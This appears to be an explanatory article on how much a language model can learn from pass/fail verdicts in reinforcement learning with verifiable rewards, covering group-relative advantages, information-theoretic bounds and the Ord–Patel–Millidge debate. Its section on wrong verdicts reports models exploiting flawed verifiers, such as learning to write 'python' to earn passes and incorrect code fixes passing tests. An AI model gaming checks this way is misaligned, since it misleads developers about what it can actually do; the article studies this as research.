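# How much a self-improving AI system can learn from pass/fail feedback

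## How a model is trained on pass/fail verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. The program, called a verifier, may be an answer key for a maths problem, a set of unit tests for code, or a proof checker. It gives each finished attempt a single verdict, pass or fail, and training then makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls RLVR a main driver of recent breakthroughs in models that reason at length before answering. But an attempt may run to tens of thousands of words, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from one yes-or-no verdict on it.

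### Learning from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary often contains around 100,000 of them. To produce text, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce different texts, and RLVR depends on this variation.

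Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining. Developers take an enormous body of existing text and, at each position, adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems. A 300-token solution supplies 300 corrections, each specifying the right token out of the whole vocabulary. The model can learn from the solution even if it could never have solved the problem alone.

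### One problem, sixteen attempts

RLVR does not use a worked solution. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model this way. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model (the model before RLVR) to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One problem in the paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1.

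In one training step the model writes 16 separate attempts at a problem like this. Each complete attempt, from prompt to verdict, is an episode. The attempt ends with an answer in a fixed place, and the verifier compares that answer with the reference, here (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. (DeepSeek also gave a separate reward for laying out the reasoning between set markers, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.)

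The verifier does not check the reasoning. In this problem, squaring both sides twice gives a fourth-degree equation whose four real roots add up to zero, but only one of them satisfies the original equation. An attempt that does all the algebra correctly but doesn't test the roots will answer 0 and get the same failing verdict as an attempt that was nonsense from its first line.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The average reward in the group is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves each passing attempt with +0.75 and each failing one with −0.25. DeepSeek then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 here, which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The result is the group-relative advantage:

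$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, 16 in this case. The scheme comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, which used 64 attempts per question and a learned scoring model instead of RLVR's verifier. *RLAX* (2025), a system for running this kind of training on TPU chips, includes a version that subtracts the mean without dividing. The division matters most when verdicts are lopsided. If only one of the 16 attempts had passed, its advantage would be about +3.87, against −0.26 for each failure, so a rare success gets a much stronger push. If all 16 get the same verdict, pass or fail, every advantage is zero and the group yields no learning signal, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO*.

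The update changes the parameters slightly, making the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely where they occurred and the tokens of the other attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is crude. The paper prints part of one attempt at this problem, in which the model reaches the fourth-degree equation by squaring, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. If an attempt like that ends in the right answer, the update makes both the abandoned algebra and the decision to start again more likely.

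Averaging over the group partly fixes this. If all 16 attempts share an opening sentence, the four passing attempts push it up by 0.75 each, the twelve failing attempts push it down by 0.25 each, and the pushes cancel exactly. A net push remains where passing and failing attempts differ, for instance where some of them stop to test the roots. With only 16 attempts, though, many irrelevant differences also leave a net push, and it takes many groups to average them out.

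DeepSeek trained a model this way for 10,400 steps, using 32 problems per step. The model's average score on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The policy gradient

The arithmetic above is an instance of a general formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

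$\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the problem, and $y$ is an attempt of $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$, given the problem and the earlier tokens. The letter $\pi$ is used because reinforcement learning researchers call the model they train a policy. $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the problems and all the attempts the model might make. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction of the steepest increase as the parameters change. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems and the model's own attempts, and $A(x,y)$ is the advantage.

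Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits the expression into two parts. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction that makes a token more likely, and the advantage measures how good the outcome was. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The logarithm comes from a short derivation. Expected reward is the sum, over every possible attempt, of the attempt's probability times its reward. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so only the probabilities need differentiating. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into the differentiated sum turns it back into an average over attempts, which can be estimated from a few samples. An attempt's probability is the product of its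 token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

This derivation doesn't depend on how the verifier reaches its verdict, so any program that returns one can serve as the verifier. But the verifier contributes only one number per attempt. The direction of every update comes from the model and the text it wrote.

The simplest form of the formula uses the raw reward in place of $A$. Subtracting a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the attempt being scored, makes each gradient estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal baseline as the expected reward for the prompt. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the probability of passing, which the group average estimates from 16 attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the update for each problem. DeepSeek's full objective also limits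 how much a shift in an attempt's probability can count in one update, and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

*DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and RLVR as the same gradient formula with different multipliers. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from outside the model and the multiplier is 1 at every token. In RLVR, the model generates the text and the verdicts determine the multiplier. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore train the model on a worked solution containing a step it would almost never write itself, while RLVR can train it on such a step only if the model happens to generate it.

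### Pass rate and pass@k

How often that happens depends on the pass rate, $p$, the probability that one attempt by a particular model at a particular problem succeeds. Pass rates vary widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems on which the model Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest was to add 1 to every number in a list, and the hardest was to undo an encoding that rotates the characters of a text in groups of three.

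A low pass rate looks different once the model may try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so pass@100 is about 63%. For a training group of 16 attempts, the same formula gives about 15%, so roughly 85 groups in 100 would contain no success and therefore provide no signal.

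For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the individual problems' pass@k values, and it can't be calculated from the average pass rate alone. For example, two models can both succeed on half of all attempts, but one with $p = 0.5$ on every problem will solve nearly all of them in ten attempts each, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest will stay at 50% however many attempts it gets. Real models fall in between. Codex solved 28.8% of its 164 test problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred. If the pass rate had been 0.288 on every problem, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the remaining 30% must have pass rates far below the average.

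Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and using an estimate of it in the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 attempts per problem and calculated the share of all possible selections of $k$ of those attempts that include at least one success. Researchers also use pass@k to measure a model's coverage, which is the set of problems it can solve within some large, stated number of attempts. What a high score proves is open to dispute, because in mathematics a lucky guess also passes.

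### Bits, entropy and mutual information

How much a verdict can teach is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Entropy is how surprising an outcome will be on average. It is one bit for a fair coin but only about 0.08 bits for a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, because tails is surprising but rare, and nearly every toss lands heads as expected.

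Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result. If the call is always correct, it gives one bit of information about the coin. If the caller instead reports a different fair coin, the call is just as unpredictable, with an entropy of one bit, but its mutual information with the hidden coin is zero. If the caller is wrong one time in ten, at random, the call gives about 0.53 bits.

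Entropy in this sense measures how unpredictable a verdict is. How much the model can learn from a verdict depends on the mutual information between the verdict and what the model doesn't yet know, such as which of its approaches to a problem is sound. Unit tests that pass faulty programs are a little like the unreliable caller.

### Why the amount matters

The amount of information in the verdicts matters most for a system that trains on its own attempts without people. Pretraining draws on text that people wrote, but no such text enters a loop where the model writes attempts, a verifier marks them and the updated model starts the next round. The verdicts may be the only new information in that loop apart from the problems themselves, unless episodes bring in something else, such as the output of code the model runs or pages it looks up. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement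 Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that many nonetheless regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a promising path to models that keep improving themselves.

Researchers hold four views on how much this training can teach a model. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), argues that it conveys very little information, because a model must generate thousands or even millions of tokens for each bit it receives. Yue and colleagues conclude from their experiments that current RLVR adds no new correct answers and only raises the probability of those the base model could already produce. Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), accepts that the bits are few but thinks a few are enough, since they bear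 directly on success at the task, while most of what pretraining conveys does not. Some researchers, including DeepSeek's, expect that search with a checker can build abilities the model lacked, much as game-playing programs found new Go strategies by playing and learning from the results.

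## The most that a series of verdicts can convey

A series of N verdicts can convey at most N bits about a task, and usually conveys far fewer. People who disagree about how much RLVR can achieve start from this limit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that for most of training, reinforcement learning gets far less information from each sample than supervised learning does. Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that a few bits are enough.

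### Deriving the bound

The verifier's rule, $R$, determines which attempts pass, and the model starts out uncertain about it. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) set out a general framework for measuring this kind of learning. They treat the unknown environment as a random variable and measure learning as the number of bits by which uncertainty about it shrinks.

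Suppose an observer knows the prompts, $X$, and every random number, $U$, that the computer will use to pick tokens. The random numbers have no connection with $R$, so they convey nothing about it. The observer can work out the first attempt exactly, but not its verdict, $V_1$. Given $V_1$, the observer can work out the first update to the parameters, then the second attempt, and so on to the end of training. The verdicts are therefore all that the observer has to get from the verifier. The chain rule of mutual information splits their total into what each verdict adds to the ones before it:

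$$I(R; V_1,\ldots,V_N \mid X,U) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I(R; V_i \mid V_{<i},X,U) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(V_i \mid V_{<i},X,U) \le N$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy, $V_{<i}$ means the verdicts before the $i$-th, and the bar means "given". The first inequality holds because a verdict can't convey more information than its unpredictability allows. The second holds because a yes-or-no outcome has at most one bit of entropy.

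A cleverer training algorithm doesn't get around this limit, because the argument doesn't depend on how the computer turns verdicts into updates. A more detailed verifier can convey more. If a program returned a verdict on each of 20 steps in an attempt, N would grow by 20 per episode instead of 1.

### How the pass rate limits each verdict

A verdict reaches a full bit only if pass and fail are equally likely. For a pass rate $p$, the entropy is

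$$h(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

Each term multiplies how often an outcome occurs by the bits it conveys when it does.

| Pass rate | Average bits per verdict, h(p) | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Groups of 16 with both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 1.6% |

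High pass rates are just as uninformative, because $h(p)$ equals $h(1-p)$. (Strictly, $p$ is the chance of a pass given everything the observer already knows. On an unfamiliar problem the first few verdicts can therefore convey more than the table shows, because they also reveal how hard the problem is.)

A rare pass carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which can be well over one. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to the average, because the failures around it carry so little. At a pass rate of 0.01, a typical run of 100 attempts contains one pass worth 6.6 bits and 99 failures worth 1.4 bits in total. That makes about 8 bits for the run, or 0.08 bits per attempt.

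Group-relative training can't use all of this information. At this pass rate, all 16 attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. The fact that they all failed conveys about 0.23 bits, but the update doesn't use that information.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, had Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, make a group of eight attempts at each task, and measured how many groups contained both passes and failures. Only 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in a batch did on software tasks, and 61 to 66 of 128 did on competition maths. They then pushed pass rates towards 50% by restarting the model partway through one of its own successful attempts if it mostly failed a task, or partway through a failed one if it mostly passed. With these restarts, the smaller of the two coding models took 170 steps instead of 300 to match its best score without them. This is decent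 evidence that the entropy of the verdicts limits how fast models train in practice, although the restarts also changed which parts of a task the model practised.

### Guessing one code in 1,024

Learning takes many attempts when the pass rate is low because a verifier only checks one proposed answer at a time. If a lock has 1,024 equally likely codes, identifying the right one takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Someone who can ask which half of the remaining list contains the code needs 10 questions, while someone who can only test one code at a time needs about 512 on average.

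Both people end up with exactly 10 bits. The first wrong guess removes one of 1,024 candidates, which provides $\log_2(1024/1023)$, or about 0.0014 bits. After 512 wrong guesses, half the candidates remain, so those guesses have provided one bit in total. If the next guess opens the lock, it provides the other nine. The number of questions needed depends on how evenly each one splits the remaining candidates, and a guess at a single code splits them about as unevenly as possible.

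Each attempt in RLVR proposes one solution, so the verifier can answer only "Is it this one?" Lu and colleagues make the same point about actions in general. If only one action earns a reward, an agent can't do better than trying them all. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that when all answers are equally likely, finding a $k$-bit answer with certainty takes $2^k - 1$ verifications, which is 1,023 for the lock. It also proves that a guesser with only $n$ verifications and $M$ equally likely answers must get $\log_2(M/(n+1))$ bits from another source to be certain of finding the right one. For the lock, 127 verifications leave 3 bits to find elsewhere, and 63 leave 4, so each well-chosen outside bit halves the number of guesses. A language model is usually much better placed than this guesser, because pretraining has already made some attempts far likelier than others.

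Even on a trivial task, gradient training with pass/fail rewards takes roughly as many attempts as guessing. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes training a small neural network to memorise one number out of N. When the network was shown the number, it learned it in 2 episodes, whatever N was. With only right-or-wrong rewards, it took 19 episodes at N = 10, 129 at N = 100 and 599 at N = 500. A guesser who never repeats a mistake would average about 5.5, 50 and 250. The network can repeat wrong guesses because a failure at most makes a guess somewhat less likely.

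The author also tried rewarding guesses for being close to the target. This reward can convey more than one bit, yet the network did much worse, needing 7,004 episodes at N = 10 and not succeeding within 10,000 at the larger sizes. The author attributes this to the network settling for partial credit on near misses. This is a toy experiment, but it shows that a reward that can convey more information doesn't necessarily lead to faster learning.

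### Bit counts for known runs

John Schulman applied the bound to real training runs in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), partly to explain why a small add-on to a model could store everything the model learned from this kind of training. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so its verdicts could convey at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its verdicts could convey at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

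Both figures assume that each verdict is equally likely to be a pass or a fail and is independent of the others. Real verdicts don't fully meet these conditions, so they convey less. For example, if a training set has an average pass rate of 50% because the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, the verdicts convey almost nothing.

Verdicts on the same problem also carry overlapping information. Suppose a problem has one right answer and the 16 attempts end in $M$ different answers. There are only $M + 1$ possible patterns of verdicts, one for each answer that might be right and one in which they all fail. The group can therefore convey at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, which is 4.1 bits even if all 16 answers differ. If all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's problems had one right answer, its verdicts could convey at most about 1.4 million bits instead of 5.3 million.

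### Whether a long gradient carries more than one bit

One objection to these counts is that an update changes billions of parameters, each by a different amount, and that an attempt of 10,000 tokens contributes 10,000 terms to the sum.

Schulman's reply starts from the formula for the update. For one attempt, the policy gradient is $G = S \times A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $S$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the attempt's probability. $S$ is the long part. But a computer can calculate $S$ from the model and the attempt before any verdict arrives, so $S$ carries no news about the verifier's rule. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no calculation on a message can add information about its source. It follows that

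$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le I((S, A); R \mid \text{history}) = I(A; R \mid S, \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The history here is the current model and the training that produced it. With a pass/fail verdict and a fixed baseline, $A$ can take only two values, so $H(A)$ is at most one bit. In a group of 16, the update depends on 16 verdicts, so it can carry at most 16 bits about $R$, regardless of how many parameters it changes.

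A pass/fail verdict conveys at most one bit, but it can change a model's behaviour a lot. Similarly, a client choosing between two thousand-page architectural plans can greatly affect what gets built without adding any detail to either plan. In RLVR, the detail comes from the model's own samples, but without a verdict those samples convey nothing new about which attempts would pass.

I think it's fair to call the dispute settled for this kind of update.

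Schulman makes this claim only about policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that trained the model to predict what it observes might learn much more from each episode.

### Wrong verdicts

Random errors reduce the maximum information a verdict can convey. If a verifier flips 10% of its verdicts at random, each one conveys at most $1 - h(0.1)$, or 0.53 bits. At that error rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's maximum would fall from 5.3 million bits to about 2.8 million.

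The proportional loss is larger when successes are rare. At a pass rate of 0.01, a verifier that randomly flips 10% of its verdicts passes about 11 attempts in 100, and nearly all of those are wrong. Each verdict conveys about 0.025 bits instead of the 0.08 bits from an error-free verifier. False passes cause most of this loss. A verifier that passes 10% of wrong attempts but never rejects a correct one conveys 0.033 bits per verdict, compared with 0.069 for one that rejects 10% of correct attempts but never passes a wrong one.

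Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar asymmetry in training. They rate a verifier by $J$, the share of correct attempts it passes minus the share of wrong attempts it passes. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1 and a coin toss has a $J$ of 0. When $J$ is above zero, noisy verdicts mostly slow learning without changing its end point. At zero the model stops improving, and below zero it gets worse, however much computing power the developer adds. But two verifiers with the same $J$ can differ in how well they work. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report Rad and colleagues' scores on code in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. At a $J$ of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with correct verdicts.

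Some models tolerate a lot of random error in the verdicts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But reversing all the verdicts on a question together destroys at most one bit per question, so it is much milder than flipping each verdict separately. In another study, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Tolerance also varies by model, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts.

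The verdicts of a consistently flawed verifier may convey plenty of bits, but $R$ in the bound is the rule the verifier applies, which may not be the rule its designers intended. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately flawed verifier. When the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

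Other flaws did less harm. When the verifier passed answers that were only close to correct, the model learned to give close answers. By about step 50 nearly every attempt passed, so the entropy of the verdicts was almost 0, and accuracy stopped rising. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format, and training was only slower. The initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome, since accuracy could collapse even if the verifier passed very few wrong answers at the start.

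Real verifiers make both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based maths checkers almost never pass a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often over formatting or notation. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and pass incorrect code. In one audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

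Whether such a flaw ruins training depends on whether the model finds it and can repeat it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models using flawed unit tests like those in existing benchmarks, and the wrong passes persisted but did not become more common. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that an audit could identify beforehand. So a flawed test suite doesn't necessarily ruin training, but a low average error rate doesn't show that the suite is safe.

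### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits how much information verdicts can add to a model. It doesn't limit what the model can do after training, because the model already has knowledge and can work out further conclusions by computation. For example, random rewards convey zero bits about a task, but in a study that Gupta and Joshi review, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

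Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improved the Qwen model. One proposal is that a detail of the update rule strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that its pretraining data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the Qwen model could complete the rest for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards barely improved the Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse, which is consistent with the gain depending on what the Qwen model had already learned.

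The choice of tasks matters too. If the lock's code is written as ten binary digits, someone could supply ten smaller tasks, each asking for one digit. One verdict is enough to determine each digit, because if 0 is wrong the digit must be 1. The system can then open the lock after ten verdicts instead of about 512. Those verdicts still convey only 10 bits, so the bound holds, but whoever devised the smaller tasks has made each verdict rule out half the remaining codes. Yueksel studies collections of tasks like these and finds that a model may not use the bits it gets. Within a fixed training budget, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) used all of them when the hidden puzzle had 5 dimensions and none when it had 11.

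Schulman's proof assumes that an attempt contains no outside information until the verdict arrives, which is false when an agent uses tools or converses with a user. If an agent runs its code and reads an error message, the message affects the rest of the attempt, so $S$ itself can carry information about the task. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must find out what a user wants. To identify one of 1,024 equally likely wishes without error, an agent needs 10 bits from the conversation, whereas the final verdict adds at most one. The paper's method gives extra reward to questions whose answers change what the agent does next, and it beat group-relative methods without that reward by 14% to 16%.

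Finally, bits differ in value. Lu and colleagues borrow an example from a 1966 paper by Howard: if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either conveys the same number of bits. They therefore count only bits about a learning target, $\chi$, which is whatever the agent needs to know to act well. In the simplest case, where knowing the target is enough to act optimally, they prove that

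$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{I(\chi; \mathcal{E}) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Gamma_t}$$

Regret is the total reward the agent loses over $T$ steps compared with the best possible behaviour, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment. $I(\chi; \mathcal{E})$ is the number of bits needed to identify the target $\chi$. $\Gamma_t$ is the square of the expected loss of reward at step $t$, divided by the bits gained about the target at that step. Identifying the best of 1,024 actions takes at most 10 bits, even if a full description of the environment would take billions. By this measure, 5.3 million bits could be plenty for a skill with a short description, but far too few for one that consists of many millions of separate facts.

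## The view that pass/fail training is starved of information

A limit of one bit per verdict matters more if the same computing power could have taught the model more in another way. Ord and Patel both compare RLVR with pretraining and conclude that RLVR supplies far less information. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that pretraining supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much per hour of training.

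### Rebuilding Ord's ratio

Ord divides the bits a model can gain from one token of pretraining by the bits it can gain from one token of RLVR.

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. If all of them were equally likely, identifying one would take $\log_2(100{,}000)$, or about 16.6 bits, and that is the most an untrained model could learn from a token. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. The preceding text makes the next token more predictable, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

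In RLVR, each attempt gives at most one bit of information, so the information per token depends on the length of the attempt. AI companies rarely publish these lengths. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version, so Ord takes 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for long reasoning. That gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

Ord bases his estimate for agents, which take many actions to complete a task, on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR let OpenAI's model o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including both what it read and what it wrote. Ord guesses that about a million of these were output, so pass/fail feedback would provide less than a millionth of a bit per output token.

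| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token, start of pretraining | 16 | Vocabulary size; a ceiling |
| Bits per token, most of pretraining | about 3 | Ord's estimate |
| Bits per verdict | at most 1 | Proof; needs a 50% pass rate |
| Tokens per reasoning attempt | over 10,000 | Ord's inference from DeepSeek's models |
| Tokens per agent attempt | over 1 million | Ord's guess |
| Computing cost of one token | the same in both | Simplifying assumption |

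Dividing 3 by 0.0001 gives 30,000 for long reasoning, and dividing 3 by 0.000001 gives 3 million for agents. Ord doesn't derive the range's lower end of 1,000, but that figure fits attempts of a few hundred tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts averaged about 500 tokens when its training began.

The assumption about compute favours RLVR because, as Millidge points out, generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than processing existing text. The gap per hour is therefore wider than the gap per token. Assuming a full bit per verdict also favours RLVR. Ord notes that many practical uses need a model to succeed more than 99% of the time, and training for that reliability means practising tasks the model almost always passes, where each verdict provides little information.

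The 5.3 million verdicts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training could carry no more information than 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, at 3 bits per token. That is roughly a dozen novels, whereas developers pretrain models on trillions of tokens.

The 3-bit figure is less reliable than it looks, because Ord's check of it depends on the choice of model. He uses GPT-4, which he takes to have about $10^{12}$ parameters of some 30 bits each and to have trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That gives it room to store about 3 bits per token, which matches the figure. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel does the same calculation for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens. It has room for only 0.075 bits per token, so it can't keep 3 bits from each one. Using 0.075 in Ord's division lowers the ratio to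 750 for long reasoning and 75,000 for agents.

Pretraining almost certainly teaches a model more per token than RLVR does on very long tasks, whatever the exact ratio. Ord's fallback argument for this needs no estimate of how much pretraining teaches. If pretraining taught less per token than the most RLVR could teach on million-token tasks, which is one bit per million tokens, GPT-4 would have learned less than about ten million bits from its entire training. That is a little over a megabyte, which is implausibly little for a model that can answer questions on law, chemistry and the plots of thousands of books.

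### Longer tasks and the cost of scaling

Ord expects the gap to grow because developers want models to handle longer tasks. METR had found that the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long it would take a person, was doubling about every seven months. If the tokens needed grow in proportion, the information per token halves over the same period. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who says that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress" if models train on projects that last a month.

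A developer could run a thousand copies of the project at once and collect up to a thousand bits a month. This is easy for coding, because each copy of the model can have its own copy of the software. But Patel's 2026 essay describes work where this approach fails. A new business, a court case or an election campaign may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can replay the same starting point thousands of times to find out which action made the difference. Newman's worry applies most strongly to such work.

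A person running a month-long project learns much more than whether it succeeded. In the essay on bits per sample, Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company. She learned mainly from what she saw while running the last one, and very little from whether it succeeded. Policy-gradient training doesn't teach a model to predict what it sees, so much of the shortage of information comes from the training method.

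*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) connects this shortage of information to the amount of computing needed to improve models. Using OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimates that raising a model's AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more computing if the model reasons for longer, but about 10,000 times more if the developer extends its reinforcement learning. Ord says this inefficiency is consistent with RLVR receiving less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing.

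This view fits the charts only loosely. They plot scores against the logarithm of computing power, so if RLVR needed a constant 10,000 times more computing per bit, its curve would sit further to the right but rise just as steeply. A shallower curve requires the information per token to keep falling during training. Ord has accepted this objection, and part of the explanation is that attempts get longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, at a fairly steady rate. When length grows in step with training, total computing grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more computing allows only 10 times more steps. A given gain would then need twice as many factors of ten in computing. Ord roughly estimates that reinforcement learning needs three times as many as pretraining, so some other cause must account for the rest.

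### Patel's argument about bits per sample

Patel splits the quantity that Ord estimates into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Long attempts reduce the first factor because each one uses a lot of computing to produce one sample. Patel shows that the second factor is usually tiny too.

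Given the text "The sky is", an untrained model might assign the correct next token, "blue", a probability $p$ of 1 in 100,000. Pretraining shows the model the correct token, which conveys $-\log_2 p$, or 16.6 bits. In pass/fail training, the model guesses a token, such as "halcyon", and learns only that this guess is wrong. The verdict on a guess conveys about 0.00018 bits on average, some 90,000 times less, even though the attempt is only one token long.

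Patel's formulas wrongly imply that verdicts convey more than labels once the pass rate is above 50%. Anyone who knows the correct answer also knows whether a guess was correct, so a verdict can't convey more than a label. The mistake is to compare the surprise of one particular answer with an average over outcomes. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing the right answer conveys 1.49 bits on average, while sampling one answer and getting a verdict on it conveys 0.91 bits. Correcting the formula strengthens Patel's case, because it removes the apparent advantage of verdicts at pass rates above 50%.

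### Pass rates on a log scale

Patel argues that bits per verdict should be plotted against pass rate on a logarithmic axis, because each tenfold increase in pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. The untrained model starts at a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, so the axis spans five tenfold increases. The pass rates at which a verdict averages half a bit or more run from 11% to 89% and fill less than a fifth of the width, and over most of the rest a verdict provides almost no information. When Patel uses an ordinary axis from 0 to 1, RLVR looks respectable, because a verdict averages at least a tenth of a bit at any pass rate from about 1.3% to 98.7%, which is nearly the whole chart.

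Patel takes that choice of axis from scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's errors to the computing power used to train it. Those laws describe how well a model predicts text, and it isn't clear that pass rates follow them. They are also power laws, which means that equal improvements multiply the computing needed by the same factor. If each tenfold rise in pass rate doubled the total computing used so far, the last of the five rises, where verdicts are informative, would take about half of the total. So the chart doesn't establish that verdicts are nearly useless for most of training, measured in computing power.

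It does show how hard it is to get started, even for a trained model. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job about once in 38,000 attempts.

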